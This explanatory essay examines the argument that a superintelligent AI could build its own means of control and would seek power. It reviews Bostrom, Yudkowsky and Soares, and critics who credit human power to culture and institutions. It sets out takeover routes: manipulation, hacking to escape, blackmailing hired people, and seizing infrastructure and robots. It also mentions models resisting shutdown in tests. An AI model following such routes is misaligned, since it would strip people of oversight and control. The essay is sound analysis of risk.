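# Whether a superintelligent AI could build its own means of control, and whether it would seek power

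## The argument in two parts

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains, from engineering to persuasion. Nobody has built one, but the startup Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024 solely to do so, and Meta has had a division named for superintelligence since 2025. The worry that people could not keep control of such a machine is much older. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would hold supremacy over the world. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could do the same again.

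Later writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned the worry into an argument with premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. It starts from a fact about people. An unarmed human is a poor match for a tiger, and nothing in the human body explains why the survival of wild tigers now depends on human decisions about land and hunting. The explanation lies in rifles, fences and roads, and in the organisations that put them to use. In its simplest form the argument runs:

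1. Humans control the planet through tools that their intelligence let them make.
2. A system much more capable than humans could make much stronger tools.
3. Power is useful for most goals.
4. So such a system, unless its goals are right, would probably use those tools to take control from people.

"Means of control" is a more exact term here than "tools". It covers anything an agent makes or acquires that lets it change its surroundings or other agents' behaviour, such as a bank account, a company or a computer virus.

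The argument is conditional on someone building a superintelligence. It includes no date for this and no reason to think that anyone will succeed. Its conclusion has an exception ("unless its goals are right") and a hedge ("probably"), and much of the disagreement is about how much these qualify the conclusion.

### What it could do and what it would do

Premises 1 and 2 together support the capability claim, that a superintelligence could build means of control strong enough to overpower humanity. Premise 3 and the conclusion express the motive claim, that a superintelligence would try to gain such power for most goals it might have.

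Both claims go a little further than their premises. Tools much stronger than ours might still be too weak to defeat several billion people who have armies and can cut the electricity. And power might be useful to a system that never seeks it.

It is easy to imagine the capability claim being true and the motive claim false. Suppose that superintelligences exist, and that any of them could design weapons no army could resist. Suppose also that all of them, whatever their goals, work like a very good calculator: a question goes in, the best available answer comes out, and the system stops. The weapons are possible and no system tries to get them. (A single harmless system would not make the point, because the motive claim is about most of the goals a superintelligence might have.)

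The motive claim can be true while the capability claim is false. Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It would take over every data centre on Earth if it could, and superintelligences with other goals would do the same. But each runs on one machine in a locked building, and every device it designs needs years of testing by human laboratory staff, who stop work once they see what the device is for.

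Separating the two claims matters most when weighing evidence. If an AI system designs a new enzyme, that is evidence about what AI can make, but not about what any system would try to do with it. A model that tries to avoid being switched off in a test provides evidence about motive, but this does not suggest that it could resist a determined engineer. Confidence in one claim should not carry over to the other either. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the capability claim a probability of 0.8, and the motive claim a probability of 0.5 if the capability claim is true. They should give the two together 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and would still have to ask how likely it is that the actual system's goals are wrong.

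The words "on the supposition" are needed because the claims are separable but not independent. A system has more reason to try to take control if it would succeed than if it would fail and be shut down.

### The terms behind each premise

In this literature, an AI system "has a goal" when its choices reliably steer towards some outcome, even as circumstances change. This definition does not require feelings or consciousness. Researchers disagree about whether future systems will have goals even in this minimal sense.

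The idea that power is useful for most goals depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. If a woman saves money to visit her sister overseas, the visit is, roughly speaking, her final goal, and saving is an instrumental one. If her sister came to her instead, she would no longer need the savings. Premise 3 concerns only instrumental goals, so it does not require an AI system to enjoy power or value it for its own sake. A system for proving theorems and a system for making paperclips share no final goals, yet both would benefit from more computers, and neither can do its work after being switched off. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

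Power, in the same premise, means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money is one example, because it can be exchanged for many other things. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, and most of it is innocent, as when a student works for a degree or a shop borrows to open a second branch. It becomes harmful when it takes power from people who have not agreed to give it up. Premise 3 covers both kinds, but the conclusion is only about the harmful kind, so the argument must also show that the power-seeking would be harmful. The extreme case is disempowerment, which is humanity's permanent loss of the ability to decide its own future. Humanity could go extinct, or people could go on living, perhaps in comfort, with no further say in what happens to them.

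The remaining terms concern the exception in the conclusion, "unless its goals are right". The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, people can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is good and act on it. Chess programs are a small illustration. They have improved enormously over the decades, but none has developed a goal besides winning at chess.

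The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce, so it gives no reason by itself to expect bad goals. That reason has to come from misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system has and those its developers intended. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing in their goals directly, and more than one set of goals can produce behaviour that scores well in training. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was not yet a plan for solving this problem for superintelligence.

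"Right" is also ambiguous. Misalignment is defined as a mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions, but those intentions may be bad. A superintelligence that did exactly what an aspiring dictator wanted would not be misaligned, yet it could still take control from everyone else. The argument usually concerns systems that depart from their developers' intentions, so a system that obeys a dictator is a separate danger.

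### How capable AI is in late 2026

No existing system is a superintelligence, but the gap has been shrinking fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information,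 reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, also appeared in November 2026. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers to use, the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

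A horizon of a working week refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not cover everything a person can do in a week. METR explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The human times come mostly from skilled professionals who had never seen the project before, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same code for years would often need much less time.

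The pace of improvement in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. Human completion times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this kind of uncertainty in the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both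 are tenfold increases.

The figures for everyday work are much lower. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam analyzed internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Models have improved somewhat on the judgment tasks. Faisal writes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below it.

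These time horizons bear on how soon the argument's condition, a system "much more capable than humans", might exist, but not on what goals it would have. A superintelligence would have to beat people at judgment as well as at code. AI may be speeding up progress towards one, since a separate METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America.

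### Four positions

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others accept both claims, and so accept the argument more or less as it stands. They think the safety of a superintelligence depends almost entirely on getting its goals right before it has the power to act on them.

Other writers doubt the capability claim. They may agree that an AI system would seek power but think that intelligence alone would not gain it much power. Some dispute the opening premise and credit human dominance to culture and institutions that many people built up over a long time, more than to individual intelligence. Others grant that premise but question the step to much stronger tools, because turning a design into a working machine takes materials, experiments and time.

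People who doubt the motive claim may still accept that a superintelligent AI could build its own means of control. They deny that it would pursue power merely because power would be useful to it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that superintelligent machines will have no desire to preserve themselves unless someone programs it into them. A more radical objection is that a superintelligence need not be a goal-seeking agent at all.

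The last group thinks the motive claim can't be settled in general, because whether a system would try to take control depends on how likely it would be to succeed, what would happen if it failed, and how much it could get by working with people instead. On this view, two systems with the same goals could behave quite differently if one had a 99% chance of winning and the other had a 1% chance and a decent offer from humans.

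## The case that a superintelligence could build its own means of control

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the capability claim in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. Humans now make steel, edit genes and own nuclear weapons, and he describes how unlikely this would have seemed to an observer five million years ago. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey had evolved shells, horns and venom in response, and neither side was winning. Our ancestors, whom Yudkowsky calls the "Squishy Things", had no significant natural weapons. They would have seemed to have no way of getting steel, because their bodies were nowhere near hot enough to melt metal and there were no steel blades lying around. Changing an animal's DNA would have seemed even less likely, since fingers are far too big to take hold of a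 molecule. The observer would also have expected any change to take millions of years, because every earlier change had.

The observer goes wrong by considering only what the animal can do directly. People can't melt iron with their bare hands, but they learned to control fire, built furnaces that made it hotter, and used the metal to make tools for further work. After enough steps like these, they could work on things as small as DNA.

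Yudkowsky uses the story to answer two common doubts about AI. One is that a program can't do much over the internet until someone builds it a robot body. Humans had no body part for making steel either, so the lack of a suitable body does not prove that an AI could do little. The other doubt is about where an AI would get money. Yudkowsky replies that the first humans did not find money either. People invented it, and it works only because they go on believing in it. He thinks these doubts come from picturing intelligence as book-learning. He uses the word to mean whatever allowed humans to do all of this, including charm and persuasion.

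These replies show that starting without money or machines is a poor reason to think an AI could never get them, but they do not show that it could. The story also obscures the fact that early humans had very good hands, while an AI system would start with none. However, the AI would start in a world already full of factories, computers and people for hire.

Later writers filled in the steps between the human record and a superintelligence. Put together, the case runs as follows, with the kind of reasoning behind each step in brackets:

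1. Intelligence gave humans means of control that nobody could have predicted from their bodies (history).
2. Intelligence well above the human level would produce means of control well beyond ours (induction from one species, with an analogy to gorillas).
3. Machines can be far more intelligent than brains (mostly engineering).
4. A system that starts with only text and a network connection could acquire money, labour and eventually machines (engineering, plus induction from what people already do online).
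5. In a conflict with humanity it would win, even though nobody can say how (analogy, usually with chess).

### Humans and gorillas

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a version of the first two steps. Humans owe their dominant position to a few abilities that other animals' brains lack. As a result, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom suggests that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

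The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. As Campanella (2024) recounts it in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and the two species still share almost 98% of their genes. So a fairly small biological difference was enough to give humans control over gorillas' future. People wanted the gorillas' land for other things, and gaining control did not take a war or even much ill will.

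This is weak inductive evidence, though, because only one species has ever built an industrial civilisation. The step from an ape's intelligence to a human's brought enormous gains, but we can't tell from one step whether the next would bring gains as large. Perhaps most useful inventions are within reach of human minds, and a better mind would only find them sooner.

Bostrom argues that humans are nowhere near the top of the scale of intelligence. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* quotes him as writing that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution raised intelligence slowly, so the first species able to build a civilisation would have been only just clever enough. It would have started straight away, and its technology would then have changed much faster than its brain. Such a species should expect to be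 near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation. This is a good reason to think that much better minds are possible, but not that control over the world would grow in proportion to intelligence.

*General intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, says that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. If one general ability lies behind nearly all human tools, then improving that ability should improve many kinds of tool at once.

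Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also draw on human history in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that groups of people have often turned small advantages in technology and planning into domination, citing the Spanish conquistadors. The example does show that a small advantage can be decisive. But the conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, and they were also helped by smallpox and local allies. The example therefore supports the critics who attribute human power to culture and circumstance at least as well as it supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

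### What machines have that brains lack

The engineering step is better supported, at least as a claim about what is physically possible. The birth canal limits the size of a human skull, but a data centre can be expanded. A person takes about 20 years to grow up and then sleeps for a third of the time. An AI system can work around the clock, and anyone with the hardware can copy it in minutes. Copies can also pass on what they have learned, so new ones don't have to start from scratch as human children do.

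Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how much faster than a person a machine could think. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million to one. They conservatively assume that it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single firing. The machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

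This estimate is not a forecast, because it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors that computation would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in sequence. The estimate also leaves out the cost of hardware and electricity. Current models run at several times human speed, far below 10,000 times.

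An AI's ability to be copied may matter more than its speed. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equal number of AI systems with human-level ability. Such numbers are plausible because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so anyone with the hardware to train a model can run a great many copies.

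Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that once a computer can do something at all, it can soon do it fast and in bulk.

Beyond speed and numbers, a system might redesign itself to be smarter, as Good suggested in 1965. Even the people who worry most about this are uncertain how far it would go. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Suppose each round of improvement yields half as much as the round before. Then all the rounds together never add up to more than twice the first. If each round instead yields 1.1 times as much as the last, the total grows without limit until something else, such as chips, runs short. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it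 could change as the system improves.

### From a network connection to money and machines

Bostrom's chapter on "cognitive superpowers" asks which skills a system would need in order to take control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he picks out six:

| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
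| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning human support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on everything else |

A system need not begin with all six abilities, because some can produce others. One that is very good at AI research could give itself social skills. The reading group also discussed how a very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and how one that was good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them. AI companies already spend enormous sums on making better AI.

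Bostrom defines these superpowers relative to other agents. A system that hacks better than any human has no hacking superpower if equally good AI systems defend its targets. So the argument works best when one system is far ahead of both humans and other AI systems.

All six superpowers are also mental abilities. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, states the premise they are meant to support: a superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. The argument must therefore also explain how a superintelligence would get the physical means.

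Yudkowsky and Soares take up this problem in "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of their book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the system would first get people to act for it, by paying them or by stealing secrets and blackmailing them. It would gain more leverage by hacking the computers that run critical infrastructure. Eventually it would control robots and other complex machinery, and would no longer need people to act for it.

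The early part of this route is easy to imagine, because many people already earn money, hire staff and run companies without meeting anyone in person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the systems his company is trying to build to work the same way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes an AI with no body that directs people, orders materials, runs experiments, and controls existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

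Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples involving real AI systems. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that tended to flatter people, so many users protested that some of the company's researchers were surprised. They note that the model had not been trying to recruit anyone. In another case, a language model with an account on X asked its followers for money to rent a server. AI Frontiers reports that the model came to hold more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency.

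These cases show that people will stand up for an AI system and give it money, but not that they would keep helping one that had turned against them. GPT-4o's users wanted a product back, and the donors were enjoying a public experiment. A system that relied on hired workers would be vulnerable for as long as it needed them, because they could quit, talk to the police or turn off the power. Later in the route, the system would remove this weakness by replacing its workers with machines. That step has the least evidence behind it, and it depends on how quickly anyone can build robots and factories.

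The whole route assumes that the system has access to a network. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares's short answer to whether developers could just keep an AI in a box is "They won't." Events have supported this prediction, as AI companies now routinely sell systems that browse the web and run code.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares say that they don't know how a superintelligence would win a conflict, and that they don't need to know this to predict that it would win. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat any human player, without being able to predict its moves. Someone who could predict all its moves would play as well as Stockfish. They call the outcome an "easy call" and the method a "hard call". *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* makes the same distinction about technology, saying that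 it is difficult to predict which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but easier to predict that they would come close to the limits that physics allows.

The analogy is a good answer to the objection that a threat can't be real unless someone can describe it in detail. A scientist in 1850 could not have described most of the weapons of 1950. Whether the analogy also supports the prediction that humanity would lose is a separate question.

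Chess players can predict results from ratings based on huge numbers of past games. Under the Elo system, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the difference in rating and a win counts as 1. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the program AlphaZero at about 3500 and a grandmaster at about 2500. That gap gives the grandmaster an expected score of about 0.003 per game. There are no such ratings for a superintelligence against humanity, because there are no past contests to base them on.

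Chess also starts from equal positions. The same post estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero without its queen would play at a level of about 1500. The grandmaster would then be 1,000 points ahead and should win almost every game. This conversion is crude, since it assumes AlphaZero would play no differently without its queen, and someone could train a program for exactly that handicap. But it illustrates how a big enough material advantage can outweigh superhuman skill, and humanity would start a conflict with the armies, the land and the power stations.

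Defenders can reply that the real world offers many more possible moves than a chessboard, and that this favours the smarter side. A chess player can't invent a new piece or persuade the opponent's bishop to change sides. In the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a LessWrong post about an experiment with chess handicaps, one reader argued that real life is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. Another answered that the world is chaotic as well as complex, so someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still struggle to make a better forecast of the weather a year ahead. The same reader added that luck might count for more than skill in a single contest.

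Both readers have a point, and the chess analogy doesn't settle which is right, because chess has no unpredictable outside events such as weather. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. That seems right. Their confidence has to come from the earlier steps of their argument, about how much more capable the system would be and how much it could acquire before anyone noticed.

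### What AI has invented so far

Those earlier steps are easier to test than they were when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. He observed that promising a trip to Mars sounds exciting, but that also promising a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for cancer and ageing "just sounds wrong". He thought this reaction was a failure of imagination, because people had already used one ability both to cure smallpox and to build aeroplanes, and one ability could also achieve everything on this list.

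AI has now delivered one item on the list. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had a full proof.

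Alpöge steered the work, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. There is no version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

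It was the second such result in about two months. In September an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The proof settled another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

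These results remove one doubt about the capability claim, because it is no longer plausible that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. The unreadable proof is also a small example of what the defenders predict, a result that people can confirm without understanding how it works.

Software security is more relevant here because a program that breaks into a computer is, unlike a proof, a means of control. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before such hacking abilities spread. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model's ability to find software flaws and to work out how to exploit known ones.

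Mythos was clearly a jump in the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free use into the project, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. They had reportedly already used several other AI tools, and their lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than those tools at finding problems.

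Claude models have helped to prove a theorem about prime numbers, and they also write working attacks on software. Nobody had to build a separate system for each task, which supports Yudkowsky's point about breadth. In both fields, though, a model can try thousands of ideas and find out almost at once whether each one works, because a computer can check a proof and an attack either succeeds or fails. Most of the other items on Yudkowsky's list can't be tested this quickly. Finding out whether a cancer drug works, for example, requires giving it to patients and waiting.

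### Waiting for experiments

This kind of waiting is the weakest part of the case. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend the case, concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humans would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent travelling by horse and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The trip now takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster, and no vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

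Proponents argue that a good enough thinker could also reduce the time spent on physical testing. Sometimes existing data already contain the answer, so no new test is needed. Sometimes many quick, unreliable tests run in parallel can replace a slow, reliable one. A designer who can't tell which of ten theories is true can sometimes build a device that works under all of them. People already plan more carefully when tests are expensive. Software engineers release half-working programs and fix them later, while the builders of space probes spend years getting everything right before launch.

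The historical examples in Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing than the general point. One is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept finding better methods, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years. But the project was planned to take 15 years, so the better methods made it about 15% faster overall. The other is Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first confirmed it on new data during the eclipse of 1919, but careful thinkers could already tell that it was right, because it explained a quirk in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Thought could replace an experiment in this case because astronomers had spent many decades measuring Mercury's position, and because a planet's orbit is much simpler than a human cell.

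Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker limit than it seems, but they don't estimate how much weaker. If a tenth of the time it takes to develop a technology is waiting that thinking can't shorten, then thinking 10,000 times faster makes development only about ten times faster. A century of human progress would still fit into a decade, but that would give people enough time to notice and respond.

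## The case that human power came from culture and institutions

Some critics dispute the premise that humans control the planet through tools that their intelligence let them make. They think a human brain is not much of an advantage by itself. People got rifles and power stations from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and from the institutions that preserved those discoveries and put them to use. If they are right, a superintelligent machine would have more intelligence than we do, but intelligence explains only a small part of human power.

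### The long wait for technology

In his online book *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman credits culture for the growth of human power, because innate intelligence stayed roughly the same while that power grew enormously. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the Industrial Revolution happened much too fast for brains to have changed.

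Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. Before farming, people controlled fire, hunted animals much larger than themselves and settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is right that most of the increase in human power came late. People born 50,000 years ago had brains like ours but could not make a steel knife.

The timing does not show that intelligence was unimportant, though. Suppose the members of one species are just clever enough to pick up useful techniques a little faster than they lose them, so that their stock of techniques doubles every 15,000 years. After 300,000 years the stock has doubled 20 times and is about a million times larger, and half of it dates from the last 15,000 years. Almost nothing would seem to happen for most of that time, and then growth would seem explosive, although the species never got any cleverer.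 A slightly less clever species that lost techniques as fast as it found them would stay where it started, so intelligence would explain which species gained power even though culture explained when.

The figures are invented, but a participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* proposes a similar threshold. The participant suggests that humans 100,000 years ago may already have stood out a little from chimpanzees, but that they only recently began to accumulate the knowledge of millions of individuals. If intelligence sets the speed at which culture grows, a machine that learned faster than people would also have a shorter doubling time.

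Human brains did change over a longer period, growing to about three times the mass of a chimpanzee's since the two lineages split roughly six million years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that culture drove much of this growth, because once there were useful techniques to learn, people who learned them well had more surviving children. *Limits to Learning* gives other examples of bodies adapting to culture. Human muscles became weaker as people used tools for heavy work, and the whites of our eyes became easy to see, which helps a learner follow an expert's gaze. Human intelligence is therefore partly an ability to learn from other people, and it may be impossible to divide the credit for human power neatly between brains and culture.

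### What nobody could invent alone

In cumulative culture, each generation learns the techniques of the one before and adds small improvements. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), describes how much of this inherited knowledge people need to survive an Arctic winter. The Inuit stretched caribou skins, scraped them, moistened them and stretched them again, then sewed them into parkas that kept heat in but let moisture out. They wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, inside two different kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C when it was below −25°C outside, with the walls kept close to freezing so that they didn't melt. The Inuit developed these techniques over many generations, but a newcomer would have to invent most of them at once to survive, because a good parka is no use to someone who can't hunt or build a shelter.

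Levy's evidence that individual cleverness is not enough comes from explorers. In 1846 the two ships of Sir John Franklin's British expedition became stuck in the ice at King William Island, which the local Netsilik Inuit considered rich in resources. The crews were well equipped, and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic trip, but they all died. A little over 50 years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived, because the Netsilik taught him how. The comparison is imperfect, since Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six companions, but the British expedition also had many intelligent men with a strong reason to work out how to survive.

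Copying can also fail if the copier leaves something out. In 1861 Aboriginal Australians gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from the seeds of a plant called nardoo. The explorers then gathered their own seeds, ground them and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen it done, but they did not roast the seed cases first. Their cakes satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

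Copying every step, even those that look pointless, can therefore be useful, and children seem to do this by nature. Levy describes an experiment in which adults used a rake, tines down, to pull sweets within reach, and many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees given a turn flipped the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better, while children copied the bad method. Faithful copying worked worse here, but it can let a species keep techniques that none of its members understands.

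### Machines that have read the library

The strongest reply to the argument from culture is that AI systems begin with most of the culture and can add to it. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written down, so a model, unlike Franklin, starts out with descriptions of Inuit clothing, as well as of steelmaking and company law. Copies of a model can divide up a job and pass on what they learn, as the members of a firm do. The argument from culture even helps explain why these systems are so capable, since they learn from far more people than any child does.

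Levy, who wrote before there were any such models, anticipated this reply. He agrees that AI systems could read our journals, newspapers and novels, and sees no obstacle in principle to their developing a culture of their own. But he thinks a copy of today's culture would not be enough in a changing world, so the systems would have to keep making discoveries, which would require disagreement. People tend to defend their own ideas and look for flaws in other people's. This is a defect in a lone thinker, but in a group it means that every idea gets a determined critic. He concludes that AI systems would have a reason to keep humanity flourishing, as a source of different opinions.

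The part about disagreement is plausible, because a million copies of one model share the same blind spots. But developers already train many different models, and Levy admits that AI systems might be able to simulate the diversity they need. Even if AI systems did value human opinions, that would give them a reason to keep people alive and thinking, but not to leave them in charge. Some of human culture has also never been written down. The explorers had watched the cooks prepare nardoo and still missed a step, and a system that had only read about a technique could easily do the same.

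Some social scientists draw a different conclusion from the fact that models learn from what people have written. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and argues that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. It compares them to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and denied that such models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. The economist Glen Weyl goes further. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of collective systems rather than machines.

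These comparisons help correct the picture of an AI as an isolated genius. But where a model got its knowledge does not determine what it can do with it. People also learn most of what they know from others, and some of them make discoveries. Unlike a library, AI models can work through a week's worth of programming, and in 2026 they proved new theorems.

The comparison with bureaucracies also offers little reassurance. The East India Company, an institution with shareholders and clerks, conquered much of India. If human power comes mainly from institutions, a power-seeking AI would do better to build or capture one than to rely on thinking alone, and it could staff it with copies of itself. Organisations are means of control just as machines are, so a superintelligent AI might be able to build its own means of control even if the critics are right about where human power came from.

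### Capability and power

The best-known version of this scepticism for present-day AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and that it will spread through society gradually, as earlier tools did. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

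Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", when they assess AI's effects. They write that "intelligence is not the property at stake". Humans have gained power over time by improving their technology, without any matching improvement in their brains. Their later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long causal chain between AI's capabilities and its effects on society, with the benefits and risks arising when people put AI to use. A very capable system has very little power if nobody has connected it to anything, and people decide whether to make each connection.

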